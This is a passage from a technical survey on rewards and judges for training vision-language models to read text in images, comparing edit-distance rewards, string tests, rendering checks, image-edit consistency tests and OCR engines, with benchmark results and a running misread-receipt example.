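The larger LLaVA student therefore fell from well above chance to slightly below it, while the smaller one improved with the same method. Lim and colleagues suggest that the larger model became more cautious and relied less on outside knowledge. This could explain why it also got worse at recognizing celebrities, but it doesn't obviously explain the OCR drop, because checking a phone number takes no outside knowledge. Two other preference-training methods they tested on the smaller student left its OCR score at 125.0.

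MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about figures, so it measures reading only indirectly. The comparison by Zhang, Yang and colleagues is still useful because they changed the reward and kept the student, questions and algorithm the same. Rewarding only exact matches with known answers raised the MathVista score to 63.1, while the reward model alone lowered it slightly. On the perception part of another benchmark, MME-RealWorld, the reward model alone raised the score from 45.2 to 46.4, and adding known answers brought it to 48.3.

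Khanbayov and Kurban's chart reader lost much more accuracy when it trained on its own majority answers, but that experiment had no separate judge. None of these studies isolates the effect of a judge's misreadings, because none recorded which wrong labels came from misread text.

The missing experiment would train three copies of a student on the same answers to the same documents, using correct labels for the first, labels with the judge's misreadings for the second, and labels with the same number of random errors for the third. It would then compare their error rates on new documents, separately for text that the judge misreads and text that it reads correctly.

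## Rewards computed from text that is already known

A program that compares the student's output with the correct text can't misread the image because it doesn't take the image as input. Liao and colleagues used known transcriptions this way to build preference pairs. The comparison can also produce a reward for each answer in reinforcement learning.

The correct text can come from people who transcribe a real page, or developers can start with the text and make a page from it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Parser*, put text and images from Wikipedia and other web sources into HTML templates with one to three columns, rendered them as page images in a browser, and used the HTML as the source of the reference. Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin (2026), in *LightOnOCR*, compiled scientific papers from their TeX source with a tool that outputs an image of each page and the text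 and position of every region.

### Edit distance as a reward

Wang and colleagues define their basic reward as

reward = 1 − D / max(N, M)

where D is the edit distance between the output and the reference, and N and M are their lengths. For 28.86 against 28.88, D is 1 and both lengths are 5, so the reward is 0.8.

Dividing by the length of the longer text keeps the reward between 0 and 1, whereas the character error rate can exceed 100%. Suppose a student transcribes a 2,000-character page correctly but then repeats itself until it has written 10,000 characters. Its character error rate is 400%, and its reward is 0.2.

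Infinity-Parser is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Wang and colleagues trained to convert page images into Markdown, a simple text format. The student writes eight versions of each page, and the reward for each version has three parts:

1. An algorithm pairs the paragraphs of the output with those of the reference to get the best overall match. The edit reward is the average similarity of the pairs, using the formula above.
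2. The count reward is 1 minus the difference in the number of paragraphs, divided by the number in the reference. If the page has ten paragraphs and the student merges two of them, it gets 0.9.
3. The order reward is 1 minus the share of paragraph pairs that are in the wrong order. Ten paragraphs form 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbors gives 44/45, or 0.98.

The sum of the three is the reward used in GRPO. To find out what each part contributes, Wang and colleagues trained separate versions of the model on 43,000 pages and tested them on OmniDocBench, a benchmark for converting documents into structured text. The table shows the overall edit distance, where lower is better.

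| Training | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.220 | 0.265 |
| Imitating the reference text | 0.198 | 0.261 |
| Edit reward | 0.169 | 0.224 |
| Edit and count rewards | 0.159 | 0.200 |
| Edit, count and order rewards | 0.141 | 0.197 |

The edit reward alone accounted for 0.051 of the 0.079 improvement in English. It also beat supervised training, which trains the student to imitate the reference token by token.

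However, better reading of characters accounts for less than half of the overall improvement. The overall distance is the average of the distances for text, formulas, tables and reading order. The English text distance fell from 0.142 to 0.076, which accounts for about a fifth of the total improvement, while reading order accounts for more than a third. The text distance counts skipped and repeated passages as well as misread characters, so it doesn't show how many wrong digits the training corrected.

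### One wrong digit on a full page

On a 2,000-character page, one wrong digit in a total lowers the edit reward by only 0.0005, while the score on a test that checks only the total drops from 1 to 0.

When similarity is averaged over paragraphs, the penalty for a wrong digit depends on the layout around it. If the page has 20 paragraphs and "Total 28.88" is one of them, the error lowers that paragraph's similarity by 1/11 and the page's by 0.0045, nine times the first figure. If the total is inside a 600-character table that counts as one paragraph, the error lowers the page's similarity by only 0.00008.

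Group normalization can make up for a small difference in reward. If eight transcriptions are identical except that six have 28.86 and two have 28.88, their rewards are 0.9995 and 1 respectively, but GRPO turns these into the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. The small constant that software adds to the denominator weakens this effect, and a constant of 0.0001 would shrink both advantages by about a third.

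But transcriptions of a full page rarely differ in only one digit. The table shows an invented group of four transcriptions and the advantage each would get from the edit reward and from a test for the total.

| Total | Other wrong characters | Edit reward | Advantage, edit reward | Advantage, test for total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.86 | 3 | 0.9980 | +1.06 | −1 |
| 28.88 | 5 | 0.9975 | +0.81 | +1 |
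| 28.86 | 9 | 0.9950 | −0.43 | −1 |
| 28.88 | 14 | 0.9930 | −1.43 | +1 |

Training with the edit reward most encourages a transcription with the wrong total and most discourages one with the right total. The reward is still correct, because the first transcription has the fewest wrong characters. Over many pages, the other errors should average out and leave a slight push toward correct digits, but a rare product code may not appear on enough pages for that push to matter.

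Neither reward shows where the student's error is. GRPO gives every token in a transcription the same advantage, so even with the test for the total, the student can learn which digit mattered only from what the higher-scoring transcriptions have in common.

### Tests for particular strings

The test for the total is an example of a method from olmOCR 2, an OCR-specialized model by Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo. Taghadouini and colleagues report that the method generates pass/fail tests from synthetic documents and rewards a transcription by the share of tests it passes. The tests resemble those in olmOCR-Bench, a benchmark from the same project.

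If a page has 20 such tests and one of them checks for 28.88, misreading the total lowers the reward by 0.05, which is 100 times the penalty from edit distance. But if the 20 strings have ten characters each, they cover only a tenth of a 2,000-character page, and the student could misread anything in the rest without losing any reward.

A test that only checks whether a string is present can also easily pass output that contains errors. A student that wrote "28.86 28.88" would pass, and so would one that misread the total but correctly copied the same amount from the card payment line below it.

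LightOnOCR-2, a one-billion-parameter model, uses the olmOCR 2 method with several additions. Its reward penalizes repetitive output, which it detects by how well the text compresses. It also checks whether mathematical formulas display without errors and rejects common formatting mistakes. The model writes 28 transcriptions of each page. Taghadouini and colleagues tested the model before and after this training stage, which isolates the effect of the rewards.

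| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-Bench, overall | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| Scientific papers | 84.9 | 89.6 |
| Mathematics in old scans | 80.3 | 85.6 |
| Tables | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| Long pages of tiny text | 89.1 | 91.4 |
| Other old scans | 47.0 | 42.2 |
| OmniDocBench, edit distance of English text (lower is better) | 0.059 | 0.082 |

The overall score rose by 1.4 points, but each score has a margin of 0.9 points either way, so the ranges overlap. The largest gains were in mathematics, which had its own reward terms. Repetitive output fell from 1.14% of transcriptions to 0.50%. But the score on old scans dropped by almost five points, and the edit distance for English text rose by more than a third.

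Similar training had an even more lopsided effect on the first LightOnOCR. Its olmOCR-Bench score rose from 76.1 to 77.7, while its edit distance for English text nearly tripled, from 0.090 to 0.267.

Formatting may explain some of this. Taghadouini and colleagues give OmniDocBench less weight because edit distance is sensitive to formatting conventions. They also reward the student for transcribing headers, footers and page numbers, which raises the distance wherever a benchmark's reference text omits them. Still, the results are consistent with a reward that ignores most of the characters on a page. They also suggest that olmOCR-Bench overstates the benefit of this kind of training, because the rewards come from tests of the same style.

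The tests for headers show how a reward term can go wrong. The original olmOCR-Bench tests reward a model for leaving out headers and footers, and Taghadouini and colleagues point out that an empty page passes all of them. They reversed these tests for training so that the student had to include the headers. As they had expected, its score on the original tests then fell from 31 to 20 because it had learned to do so.

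Taghadouini and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the rewards on olmOCR 2's performance. In their comparison, olmOCR 2 scores 80.4 on olmOCR-Bench and an earlier release of olmOCR scores 76.1, but the two may differ in more than the reward.

String tests can also measure how well a model resists its language prior. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* introduces CHAOS-Bench, which changes one character in each of two or three words on a page from an academic paper to make the words meaningless, then checks whether the altered words appear in the transcription. HunyuanOCR-1.5 kept 14.15% of them, while the five other OCR-specialized models in the comparison each kept at most 6.33%.

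These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Lee and colleagues. MinerU2.5-Pro kept 6.33% of the altered words in CHAOS-Bench, but its low error rate in their test implies that it kept roughly nine in ten scrambled English words. A single changed letter may be easier to miss than a scrambled word, and a page with only two odd words gives less evidence that other words are altered too, but neither difference seems enough to explain so large a gap. Until someone runs both tests on the same pages, the CHAOS-Bench scores are better for ranking models than for estimating how often they restore altered words.

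### Different rewards for different tasks

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *HunyuanOCR Technical Report*, trained the predecessor of HunyuanOCR-1.5 with a separate reward for each kind of task. For document conversion, the reward is based on the normalized edit distance. For text spotting, where the student must locate each piece of text as well as read it, the program first matches the student's boxes to the correct ones by overlap. Each matched pair scores 1 minus the normalized edit distance. Each unmatched box scores 0, whether the student missed it or invented it. The reward is the average of these scores.

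This reward penalizes errors in short strings more than a page-level edit distance does. On a receipt with 30 boxes, one of which contains only 28.88, a wrong digit lowers that box's score from 1 to 0.8 and the average by 0.007. The reward penalizes invented text even more. If the student reads all 30 boxes correctly but adds a tax amount where there is only a coffee stain, the average falls to 30/31, a loss of 0.032.

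Lyu and colleagues report that the OmniDocBench score rose from 92.5 to 94.1 after reinforcement learning. The reward for document conversion is purely rule-based, so no judge scored those answers. Text spotting improved by more than two points on artistic lettering and screenshots. Extracting fields from cards and receipts improved by about two points, and the average OCRBench score rose by 3.3 points. The researchers credit those last two gains to judges that compare answers with a reference. All tasks shared one training run, so practice on one may have helped with another.

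*HunyuanOCR-1.5* uses separate rewards for tables and charts because edit distance suits them badly. The same formula in a table cell can be written in different ways that look identical on the page. A chart's data can be listed in any order, so comparing the raw strings would penalize a correct answer that starts with a different bar. The table reward first removes differences in style, then weights content and structure equally. The chart reward converts the model's answer and the reference to plain data tables and compares the entries regardless of order.

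The report on HunyuanOCR-1.5 doesn't isolate the effect of these rewards. On a newer version of OmniDocBench, the model scores 94.74 and its predecessor 92.03, but the developers also changed the training data and raised the maximum image resolution from 2K to 4K.

Training for both models skips questions on which all the student's answers earn the same reward. This saves computing time, since GRPO can't learn from them, but it also discards any misreading that the student makes every time, even though comparison with the reference text would reveal it. A full page stays in training because the answers differ elsewhere, but the shared error lowers every reward equally and cancels out of the advantages. Imitating the reference text or training on preference pairs, as Liao and colleagues did, can correct such an error because the correct digits are in the training data.

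### When the page is illegible

A reward computed from known text can favor invented readings when the image no longer shows that text. Suppose developers render a receipt with a tax of 2.14, then add a stain that hides the amount. The reference still contains 2.14. A student that invents 2.80 gets two of the four characters right and receives an edit reward of 0.5 for that field. If it writes "[illegible]", it gets 0 because none of the characters match. Training would push the student toward plausible guesses, even though the reference is accurate.

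To prevent this, developers have to record what a reader can still see in the damaged image. KIE-HVQA, the benchmark of blurred and covered documents, labels which characters are legible in identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. Its developers also trained a model with a reward for reporting when text is illegible. The model did better than GPT-4o on the benchmark, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result doesn't show how the method compares with current models.

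The size of such a reward determines when a student should guess. Suppose that on a damaged field a correct reading earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and "illegible" earns 0.3. The student then does better to guess only if it is more than 30% sure of its reading. On legible text, "illegible" has to earn 0, or the student could collect the reward by refusing to read anything difficult. The reward for "illegible" should probably be higher for a prescription than for a shopping receipt, because a wrong dose does more harm than a missing one.

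Blank pages are simpler. If the reference is empty, the edit distance equals the length of whatever the student writes, so a single invented word brings the reward to 0. LightOnOCR-2 learns this case before the reward stage, from blank pages paired with empty transcriptions. In its developers' test on 1,000 images without text, HunyuanOCR-1.5 correctly reported that there was none in 99.8% of them, compared with 78.1% for its predecessor. The developers attribute the improvement to a new way of handling such images and don't measure what the rewards contributed. This result shows that a model can learn not to invent text on an empty image, which is much easier than leaving one stained line blank on an otherwise legible receipt.

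### Errors in the reference

Some references that developers treat as correct come from other models. For the real documents in their data, Wang and colleagues ran specialized models for layout, text, formulas and tables, compared the results with those of vision-language models, and kept the regions where the outputs agreed. This filters out many errors made by individual models, but a misreading that all the models share becomes the reference. Three experts inspected about 5% of the data, and the researchers revised their filtering rules at least five times. These steps help with recurring problems, but no person checked most of the pages.

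Errors in the reference do the most damage in string tests, which are also the best at catching a wrong digit. If the reference for a 2,000-character page contains a wrong total, a student that reads the total correctly loses 0.0005 under the edit reward but fails the whole string test. Developers who use string tests therefore need either cleaner references or tests limited to text they rendered themselves.

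Errors can also enter before the reward stage. LightOnOCR-2 was first trained on 43 million pages, many of them transcribed by the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Lee, Mohta and colleagues found that when that model misreads scrambled words, it tends to restore the originals. A model trained to imitate its transcriptions may also learn to correct typos, and a later reward stage that tests a few strings per page might not undo this.

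### Synthetic pages and real ones

Pages that developers render from source text have accurate references, but they look different from real documents such as crumpled receipts. This mismatch may explain the drop in LightOnOCR-2's score on old scans. The model's rewards came largely from tests on synthetic documents. It improved on scientific papers and tables but got worse on old scans, which probably resemble the synthetic documents least. Taghadouini and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they found a compromise by averaging the model's weights from before and after the reward stage. With 40% of the change applied, the score on old scans was 45.4 and the overall score was 82.4.

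Lyu and colleagues measured the effect of page condition more directly. They printed the pages of OmniDocBench, folded and bent them, and photographed them in different lighting. The text stayed the same, so the original references still applied. The table shows the edit distance for text on the original and photographed pages.

| Model | Original pages | Photographed pages |
|---|---|---|
| HunyuanOCR | 0.042 | 0.081 |
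| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.075 | 0.118 |
| MinerU2.5 | 0.047 | 0.218 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 0.035 | 0.232 |

PaddleOCR-VL was the most accurate of these four on the original pages and the least accurate on the photographs. Some of its errors on the photographs may come from failing to find the text, because it, like MinerU2.5, divides a page into regions before reading each one. A reward computed from clean pages would have been high for PaddleOCR-VL and would not have revealed its weakness on photographs.

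Lyu and colleagues used the photographs only for testing. For training, they simulated folds, blur and uneven lighting in software, which takes much less work. Developers could also compute training rewards from photographs of printed pages, which would have real defects and a reference text that no model had to read from the image. This would take a lot of manual work, and developers would still have to mark any text hidden by a fold or shadow.

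### Answers that a transcription can't settle

Many questions about a document have a single answer that follows from its text. If developers know every price in the toy-gun picture, a program can calculate that the cheapest pair costs $43.08. To create questions that span several pages, HunyuanOCR-1.5's developers extracted the text from PDF files and had a language model write questions and answers from it. They removed questions whose answers didn't agree with the text. The language model never had to read an image, although it could still misunderstand the text.

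Scoring these answers usually requires a judge with a reference answer, because correct answers can be worded differently. In both HunyuanOCR models, the judge scores such answers 1 or 0. It gives translations of text in images up to 5 points, and the developers stretch the middle of the scale so that small differences between mediocre translations count for more. In HunyuanOCR-1.5, the judge also receives the source text, so it can detect a wrong price in a translation without reading the image, but it might still give the translation 4 out of 5.

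Requests such as "Explain this invoice to my mother" or "Is this contract fair?" have no reference of this kind, because good answers can differ in almost every sentence. A program with the correct transcription could still check the figures an answer quotes, and would find that 28.86 isn't on the invoice. It couldn't check whether the explanation was clear, or whether the student had quoted a real figure from the wrong line. A judge has to rate those qualities, and if its overall score also covers accuracy, a friendlier explanation can again outweigh a wrong digit. Making the figure check a separate requirement would avoid that, but only for documents whose text is already known.

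## Checks when the correct text is not known

Most images used for AI feedback have no trusted transcription, so a program can't look up the correct total on a receipt and compare it with the student's 28.86. Developers can instead compare the student's reading with an OCR engine's. They can also turn the student's transcription back into an image and compare it with the original, or edit the receipt image and check that the student's answer changes to match.

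### A second reading from an OCR engine

The simplest check uses an engine without a judge. The engine transcribes the receipt, and a program searches the text for the student's answer. If the student answers 28.86 but the engine reads 28.88, the program flags the answer. This only works for answers that appear in the image. The correct total for the two toy guns, $43.08, isn't on any price tag, so the program would flag that too.

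Alternatively, developers can give the engine's output to the judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4V and an early Gemini model as judges. Their method, UniHD, checks an answer claim by claim:

1. The judge writes questions about each claim, such as "What is the total on the receipt?", which determine the tools to use.
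2. The tools examine the image. For claims about text, the tool is MAERec, a model built to recognize text in photos. Other tools detect objects or search the web.
3. The judge gets the image, the claims and the tools' results, and decides whether each claim is true.

The table compares UniHD with the same judges working without tools, on claims from captions and answers about images.

| Judge | Wrong claims caught, no tools | Wrong claims caught, tools | Correct claims accepted, no tools | Correct claims accepted, tools |
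|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 85.3% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Gemini | 66.8% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |

These figures combine all claim types and all tools. Chen and colleagues report that the tools improved verdicts on text and general facts but made little difference for attributes such as color.

They also show how the method can fail. In one case, a tool returned wrong evidence and the judge followed it. In another, the evidence was right but GPT-4V kept its original, wrong verdict. So the judge may accept 28.86 even if the engine reads 28.88.

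### Where the extra text helps

More recent experiments mostly give OCR text to models that answer questions, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. The clearest gain is on documents in Khmer, a script that the model reads badly. In *Do MLLMs Really Understand Low-Resource Khmer Documents?* (2026), adding OCR text raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 51.9% to 61.9% with Tesseract and 61.6% with PaddleOCR. On 50 questions with mixed-script answers, accuracy rose from 14% to 54% and 56% with the two systems. But when the answer was in Khmer script, the model was right only 16% of the time with Tesseract and never with PaddleOCR.

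Output from a parser based on a vision-language model left overall accuracy at 51.1%, so the benefit seems to depend on which system does the second reading, not just on having text in the prompt.

Extra text can also help a model use information already visible in an image. *Found but Not Read* (2026) gave six models 16 page images each, with and without passages from the PDF's own text that matched the question. All six answered more questions correctly with the passages, although the same words were visible in the images. A judge that can read a total but doesn't check it might benefit similarly.

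Giving a model OCR text does not always help. In *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), OCR text did not help either of two Qwen3-VL models on 528 visual questions, even though the prompt described the image as the primary source. The researchers suspect that the models could already read most of the text. The OCR output added duplicated fragments, broken symbols and lines in the wrong order, which the models may have trusted too much. *OCRBench v2* (2025) also found little benefit from adding PaddleOCR's output.

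None of these experiments tests handwriting or stylized signs separately, and an engine designed for printed pages would probably add more noise on both. Transcribing handwritten schoolwork can also correct a student's error before the judge sees it. An engine is less likely to do this because, according to Lee and colleagues, engines have essentially no language prior, but it may not be able to read the handwriting at all.

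### Having the judge read first

A judge can provide the second reading itself if it reads the image before it considers the answer. The verifier in *TIM-PRM* (2025) asks independent questions about the image to avoid just confirming the student's claim. For the receipt, it would ask "What is the total?" instead of "Is the total 28.86?" In *Grounding the Score* (2026), a model extracts a structured description of the image once. The method compares this description with the visual facts that a solution relies on and adjusts the judge's scores accordingly. Both methods make the judge less likely to be swayed by the student's answer, but a judge that reads the total as 28.86 on its own will still approve that answer.

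Zhang, Liang and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to check a transcription. In one, the model saw the page and scored the transcription. In the other, the model transcribed the page itself, and a program measured how much the two texts differed. People had rated transcriptions of 1,000 PDF pages for quality, from 0 to 1. The table gives F1 scores for how well each method, using Qwen2-VL-72B, identified the pages in each quality range.

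| Human rating | Model scores the transcription | Program compares two transcriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 72.3 | 66.1 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 23.0 | 40.1 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 11.4 | 28.5 |
| 0.0–0.3 | 52.8 | 69.6 |
| Overall | 39.8 | 51.0 |

Comparing transcriptions worked better than the other method overall, but worse on nearly perfect pages. A receipt with one wrong digit would probably be rated nearly perfect, so the test doesn't show whether either method would catch the misread total of 28.86. To catch such an error, the program should compare the two totals directly, because one digit barely changes the similarity between two full-page transcriptions.

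### Turning the transcription back into a picture

Rendering gives the judge two pictures to compare. If a receipt's total is 28.88 and the student transcribes it as 28.86, software draws a clean version of the receipt with the student's total, and the judge compares it with the photo. The 6 in the drawing is clear, but the judge still has to recognize that the last digit in the photo is an 8.

*OCR-EDR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge the original image, the transcription and a rendering of the transcription. It tests judges on 900 text and formula transcriptions by DeepSeek-OCR, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, of which 457 are correct and 443 contain errors in five categories.

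| Category | Cases | Example on a receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid output | 30 | The transcription is empty or software can't display it |
| Global mismatch | 40 | The text comes from a different document |
| Completeness | 125 | The tax line is missing |
| Content | 110 | The total is 28.86 instead of 28.88 |
| Structure | 138 | Prices appear next to the wrong items |

These are mistakes that models actually made, not planted errors, so a judge may make the same ones. The next table shows how many errors each judge missed and how many correct transcriptions it rejected. The counts follow from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

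| Judge | Errors missed, of 443 | Correct outputs rejected, of 457 |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 426 (96%) | 0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 401 (91%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 135 (30%) | 32 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93 (21%) | 17 (4%) |
| DOCR-Inspector-7B | 34 (8%) | 157 (34%) |
| DocEDR | 32 (7%) | 15 (3%) |

The first four judges are general vision-language models, and two of them approved almost everything. DOCR-Inspector is a specialized judge that works without the rendering. DocEDR is the version of Qwen3.5-9B that Zhao and colleagues trained for this task. They don't break the results down by the system that made the error, so the table doesn't show whether the Qwen judges were more lenient toward Qwen3.5-27B.

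The closest figures for errors in single characters, numbers or words come from a harder subset, where Qwen3.5-9B missed 27% of content errors and DocEDR missed 4%. A rule that flagged text only when its normalized edit distance from the correct transcription was above 0.1 missed every local error.

Most of DocEDR's advantage comes from training, not rendering. A version trained without rendered images missed 35 errors and rejected 28 correct outputs, compared with 32 and 15 for the full version. Rendering mainly prevents false alarms, because the same formula can be written in several ways that look identical when rendered. A printed total has far fewer such variants, so rendering would probably do little to help a judge catch an error like 28.86.

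### Repairing the error

DocEDR can also correct a transcription, have it rendered again and check the result. It repaired 86% of the wrong transcriptions so that they rendered identically to the correct version. Qwen3.5-397B, which had one attempt and no new rendering, repaired 72%. For text alone, the figures were 91% and 81%.

New renderings matter more for repair than for diagnosis. When Zhao and colleagues let DocEDR make repeated edits without them, it matched the reference exactly in 67% of cases, compared with 72% for a single edit. With updated renderings, repeated edits reached 82%. The model apparently can go on to make more wrong edits when it isn't shown the results of earlier ones.

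A repair from 28.86 to 28.88 could become a preference pair, with the repaired transcription as the chosen answer, but Zhao and colleagues don't train a student this way. DocEDR altered about 7% of transcriptions that were already correct, and those changes would produce wrongly labeled pairs.

### A rendering reward for tables

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MonkeyOCR v1.5 Technical Report*, use rendering directly in training. The student converts a picture of a table into HTML, which software renders. A reward model receives the original picture, the HTML and the rendering, and predicts whether the table is correct. This allows the student to train on tables that nobody has transcribed.

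Training the reward model still requires some tables whose correct text is known. The model's developers planted errors in correct HTML and also collected the student's own wrong outputs. These outputs are valuable because they expose the reward model to misreadings the student actually makes.

On a set of complex tables, MonkeyOCR v1.5 scored 90.9, compared with 88.4 for MinerU2.5 and 81.7 for PaddleOCR-VL. The developers credit the rendering reward, but these models differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't include a version of MonkeyOCR v1.5 trained without that reward. *DocPO* (2026), which proposes rewards based on references, describes the rendering approach as favoring visual structure over exact characters. A reward model that favors structure in this way could easily approve a well-formed table with 28.86 in the last cell.

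### Editing the image

A model's answer should change in a predictable way when the image changes. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, test this with charts that a program draws from data:

1. The model answers a question about the chart. Suppose it reads a bar as 40.
2. The program edits the data, for example by doubling every value, and redraws the chart in the same style.
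3. The model answers the same question about the new chart.
4. The program doubles the first answer and compares the result, 80, with the second answer. Numerical answers may differ by up to 5%.

Doubling the data in a chart can expose a model that always adds 5 to the true value. If a bar's true value is 35, the model first reads 40. After doubling, the bar is 70 and the model reads 75, but twice its first reading would be 80. Redrawing the chart in another style would not expose the error, because the model would read 40 again. Adding 10 to the data would not expose it either, because the model would read the new value of 45 as 50, which is the expected increase of 10.

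An edit to the data misses an error when changing the misread value gives the same result as misreading the changed value. Suppose the model reads a true value a as αa + β. Multiplying the data by c makes these two results differ by β(1 − c), and adding δ makes them differ by δ(α − 1). If c ≠ 1 and δ ≠ 0, both differences are zero only when the model reads correctly (α = 1 and β = 0). Using both edits therefore exposes every error of this form, if the comparison is exact.

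Khanbayov and Kurban focused on wrong answers that stayed mostly the same across eight chart styles. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 97 such answers out of 900. The table shows how often each edit exposed them, counting only questions the edit applied to.

| Edit | Wrong answers exposed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the values | 57 of 64 (89%) |
| Add a constant | 48 of 64 (75%) |
| Remove the largest value | 4 of 24 (17%) |
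| Swap two labels | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| Change the axis range | 13 of 97 (13%) |

Changing the axis range is a control because it doesn't change the correct answer. At a threshold that also flagged 14% of correct answers, the combined test caught 54% of the 97 errors. Using the model's own token probabilities instead caught 26% at the same false alarm rate.

### Errors that no edit exposes

No edit exposed 28 of the 97 errors. Mixed-up labels are a likely cause. If a model always confuses the bars for coffee and tea, it still confuses them after those two labels are swapped, so the answers still match. Six labels can be assigned in 720 ways, and 48 of these would pass a check that swaps one pair. Moving every label by one position reduces that number to six. On 150 charts with six labels, this rotation exposed 44% of label errors, compared with 5% for the swap. Swapping several different pairs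 would also expose more errors than repeating one swap.

The researchers classified 200 wrong answers by hand, without using the consistency scores, and put 151 in the numerical group and 49 in the label group. The edits exposed 92% of the numerical errors and 30% of the label errors. This supports the predicted difference, but the numerical category is very broad. Any wrong number equals the correct one plus some constant, so classifying an error as numerical doesn't show that the model would make the same error on another chart.

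The misread receipt doesn't fit the formula, because the size of the error depends on the digit. The next table assumes that the student misreads a final 8 as 6 and reads everything else correctly.

| Edit to 28.88 | New total | Student reads | Expected from 28.86 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10.00 | 38.88 | 38.86 | 38.86 | Yes |
| Add 0.01 | 28.89 | 28.89 | 28.87 | No |
| Double | 57.76 | 57.76 | 57.72 | No |

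Edits that replace the final 8 expose the error, but only if the program requires an exact match. The mismatches are about 0.07%, far below the 5% tolerance that Khanbayov and Kurban use for charts. Printed amounts should match to the cent.

A larger problem is that a program can't double the total on a photographed receipt without knowing the total. If another model supplies it and makes the same misreading as the student, 28.86, the edited receipt will show 57.72 and the student's error will pass the test. Developers who have the original data can usually compute the right answer, so they don't need this test.

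Khanbayov and Kurban tried the doubling edit on ChartQA charts. A separate model first extracted the data, succeeding on 94.8% of the charts. GPT-4o's answers failed the test 47.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4's failed 22.0%. These rates measure inconsistency rather than wrong first answers, because a mistake on the edited chart or in the extracted data can also cause a mismatch. The method doesn't cover scanned figures.

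Software could make some edits by moving pixels, without extracting the text. For example, if an image shows 28.88 and the student reads 28.86, software could swap the last two digits, which would leave the true number unchanged. If the student reads 28.86 again, it fails the test, because its first answer implies that the edited image should read 28.68. But if it misread a faint 8 and the error moves with that digit, it will read 28.68 and pass. This check is only a suggestion, and pasting small patches might introduce new misreadings.

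### When the engine and the judge disagree

With the student's answer at 28.86, an engine and a judge can agree or disagree in four ways.

| Judge reads | Engine reads | What the check shows |
|---|---|---|
| 28.88 | 28.88 | The answer is probably wrong |
| 28.86 | 28.88 | The engine has found a possible shared misreading |
| 28.88 | 28.86 | The judge may be right, but the engine supports the student |
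| 28.86 | 28.86 | Nothing looks wrong, so the error passes |

The second and third rows need a decision, and always trusting the engine would be a mistake. Suppose the engine misreads 4% of totals and the judge misreads 1%, independently. Only the engine is wrong in 0.04 × 0.99 = 4.0% of cases, and only the judge is wrong in 0.01 × 0.96 = 1.0%. The judge is therefore right in about four out of five disagreements. If the error rates were reversed, the engine would be right in about four out of five.

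Whether a vision-language model or a dedicated OCR tool reads text more accurately depends on the document. In *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026), a vision-language model transcribed archival documents with a word error rate of 1.1%, about a third of the rate for ABBYY FineReader, a commercial OCR product. But in *Context-Independent OCR with Multimodal LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were less accurate than Microsoft's Azure OCR service on isolated Japanese characters below 150 pixels per inch, and about equal to it at 300. Developers can estimate the accuracy of both on their own documents by transcribing a small sample by hand and comparing each output with it.

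When two readings disagree, other text in the image can sometimes show which is right. If a receipt lists items at 12.50 and 13.98 and a tax of 2.40, the total should be 28.88. This sum is better evidence than a third reading of the blurred digit, although a discount or another misread price could make it wrong.

Developers can also send images to a stronger model when other models disagree about the text. Zhang, Liang and colleagues tried this on OCRBench v2 with GPT-4o as the stronger model. Sending the 24.9% of images with the most disagreement raised accuracy by 5.1 points, more than half of the 8.8-point gain from sending 91.2%. But GPT-4o also saw the earlier transcriptions, so an error that several models had agreed on could influence it.

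If the readers still disagree, dropping the pair is safer than guessing, but it also removes the hardest text from the training data. Human transcribers would be most useful on these disputed images and on a random sample of the images where the readers agree. Checking that sample is the only way to find totals that every reader got wrong.

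## Judges that see the text at higher resolution

A judge that reads 28.88 as 28.86 may have received an image too small to show the difference. If resizing removed the detail, a larger image can restore it. If the photo itself is blurred, a larger copy won't help, and the judge should report that the total is illegible. Higher resolution may also not help a judge that receives a clear 8 but still approves 28.86 because it follows the student's answer or its own language prior.

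### What a page and a line cost

Developers can raise the limit on image size, so that the encoder receives the whole page in more detail. Or they can let the judge crop the image:

1. The judge looks at a reduced copy of the page and finds the line it needs.
2. It requests a crop by giving the coordinates of that line.
3. Software cuts the area out of the original image and enlarges it if necessary.
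4. The encoder turns the crop into additional tokens, and the judge reads the line again before it gives a verdict.

The table compares the costs for an A4 page of 10-point type scanned at 300 pixels per inch. It assumes that each image token covers 32 × 32 pixels, as in Qwen3-VL.

| What the judge receives | Size in pixels | Image tokens | Type height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page, capped at one megapixel | 843 × 1,191 | about 980 | 14 pixels |
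| Whole page at full resolution | 2,481 × 3,507 | 8,580 | 42 pixels |
| One line cropped from the scan | 2,481 × 96 | 234 | 42 pixels |
| Capped page and cropped line | both of the above | about 1,210 | 42 pixels on the line |

The crop shows the total as clearly as the full scan does and uses about a seventh of the tokens. In training, a judge that scores eight answers in separate prompts processes about 69,000 image tokens at full resolution and 9,700 with crops, unless the software reuses the encoded page. But cropping requires at least one more call to the model, and the judge has to pick the right line from the blurry copy.

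The crop also has to come from the original scan. Doubling a crop's width and height quadruples its token count to 936 but adds no detail that the source lacks.

### Resolution and clean print

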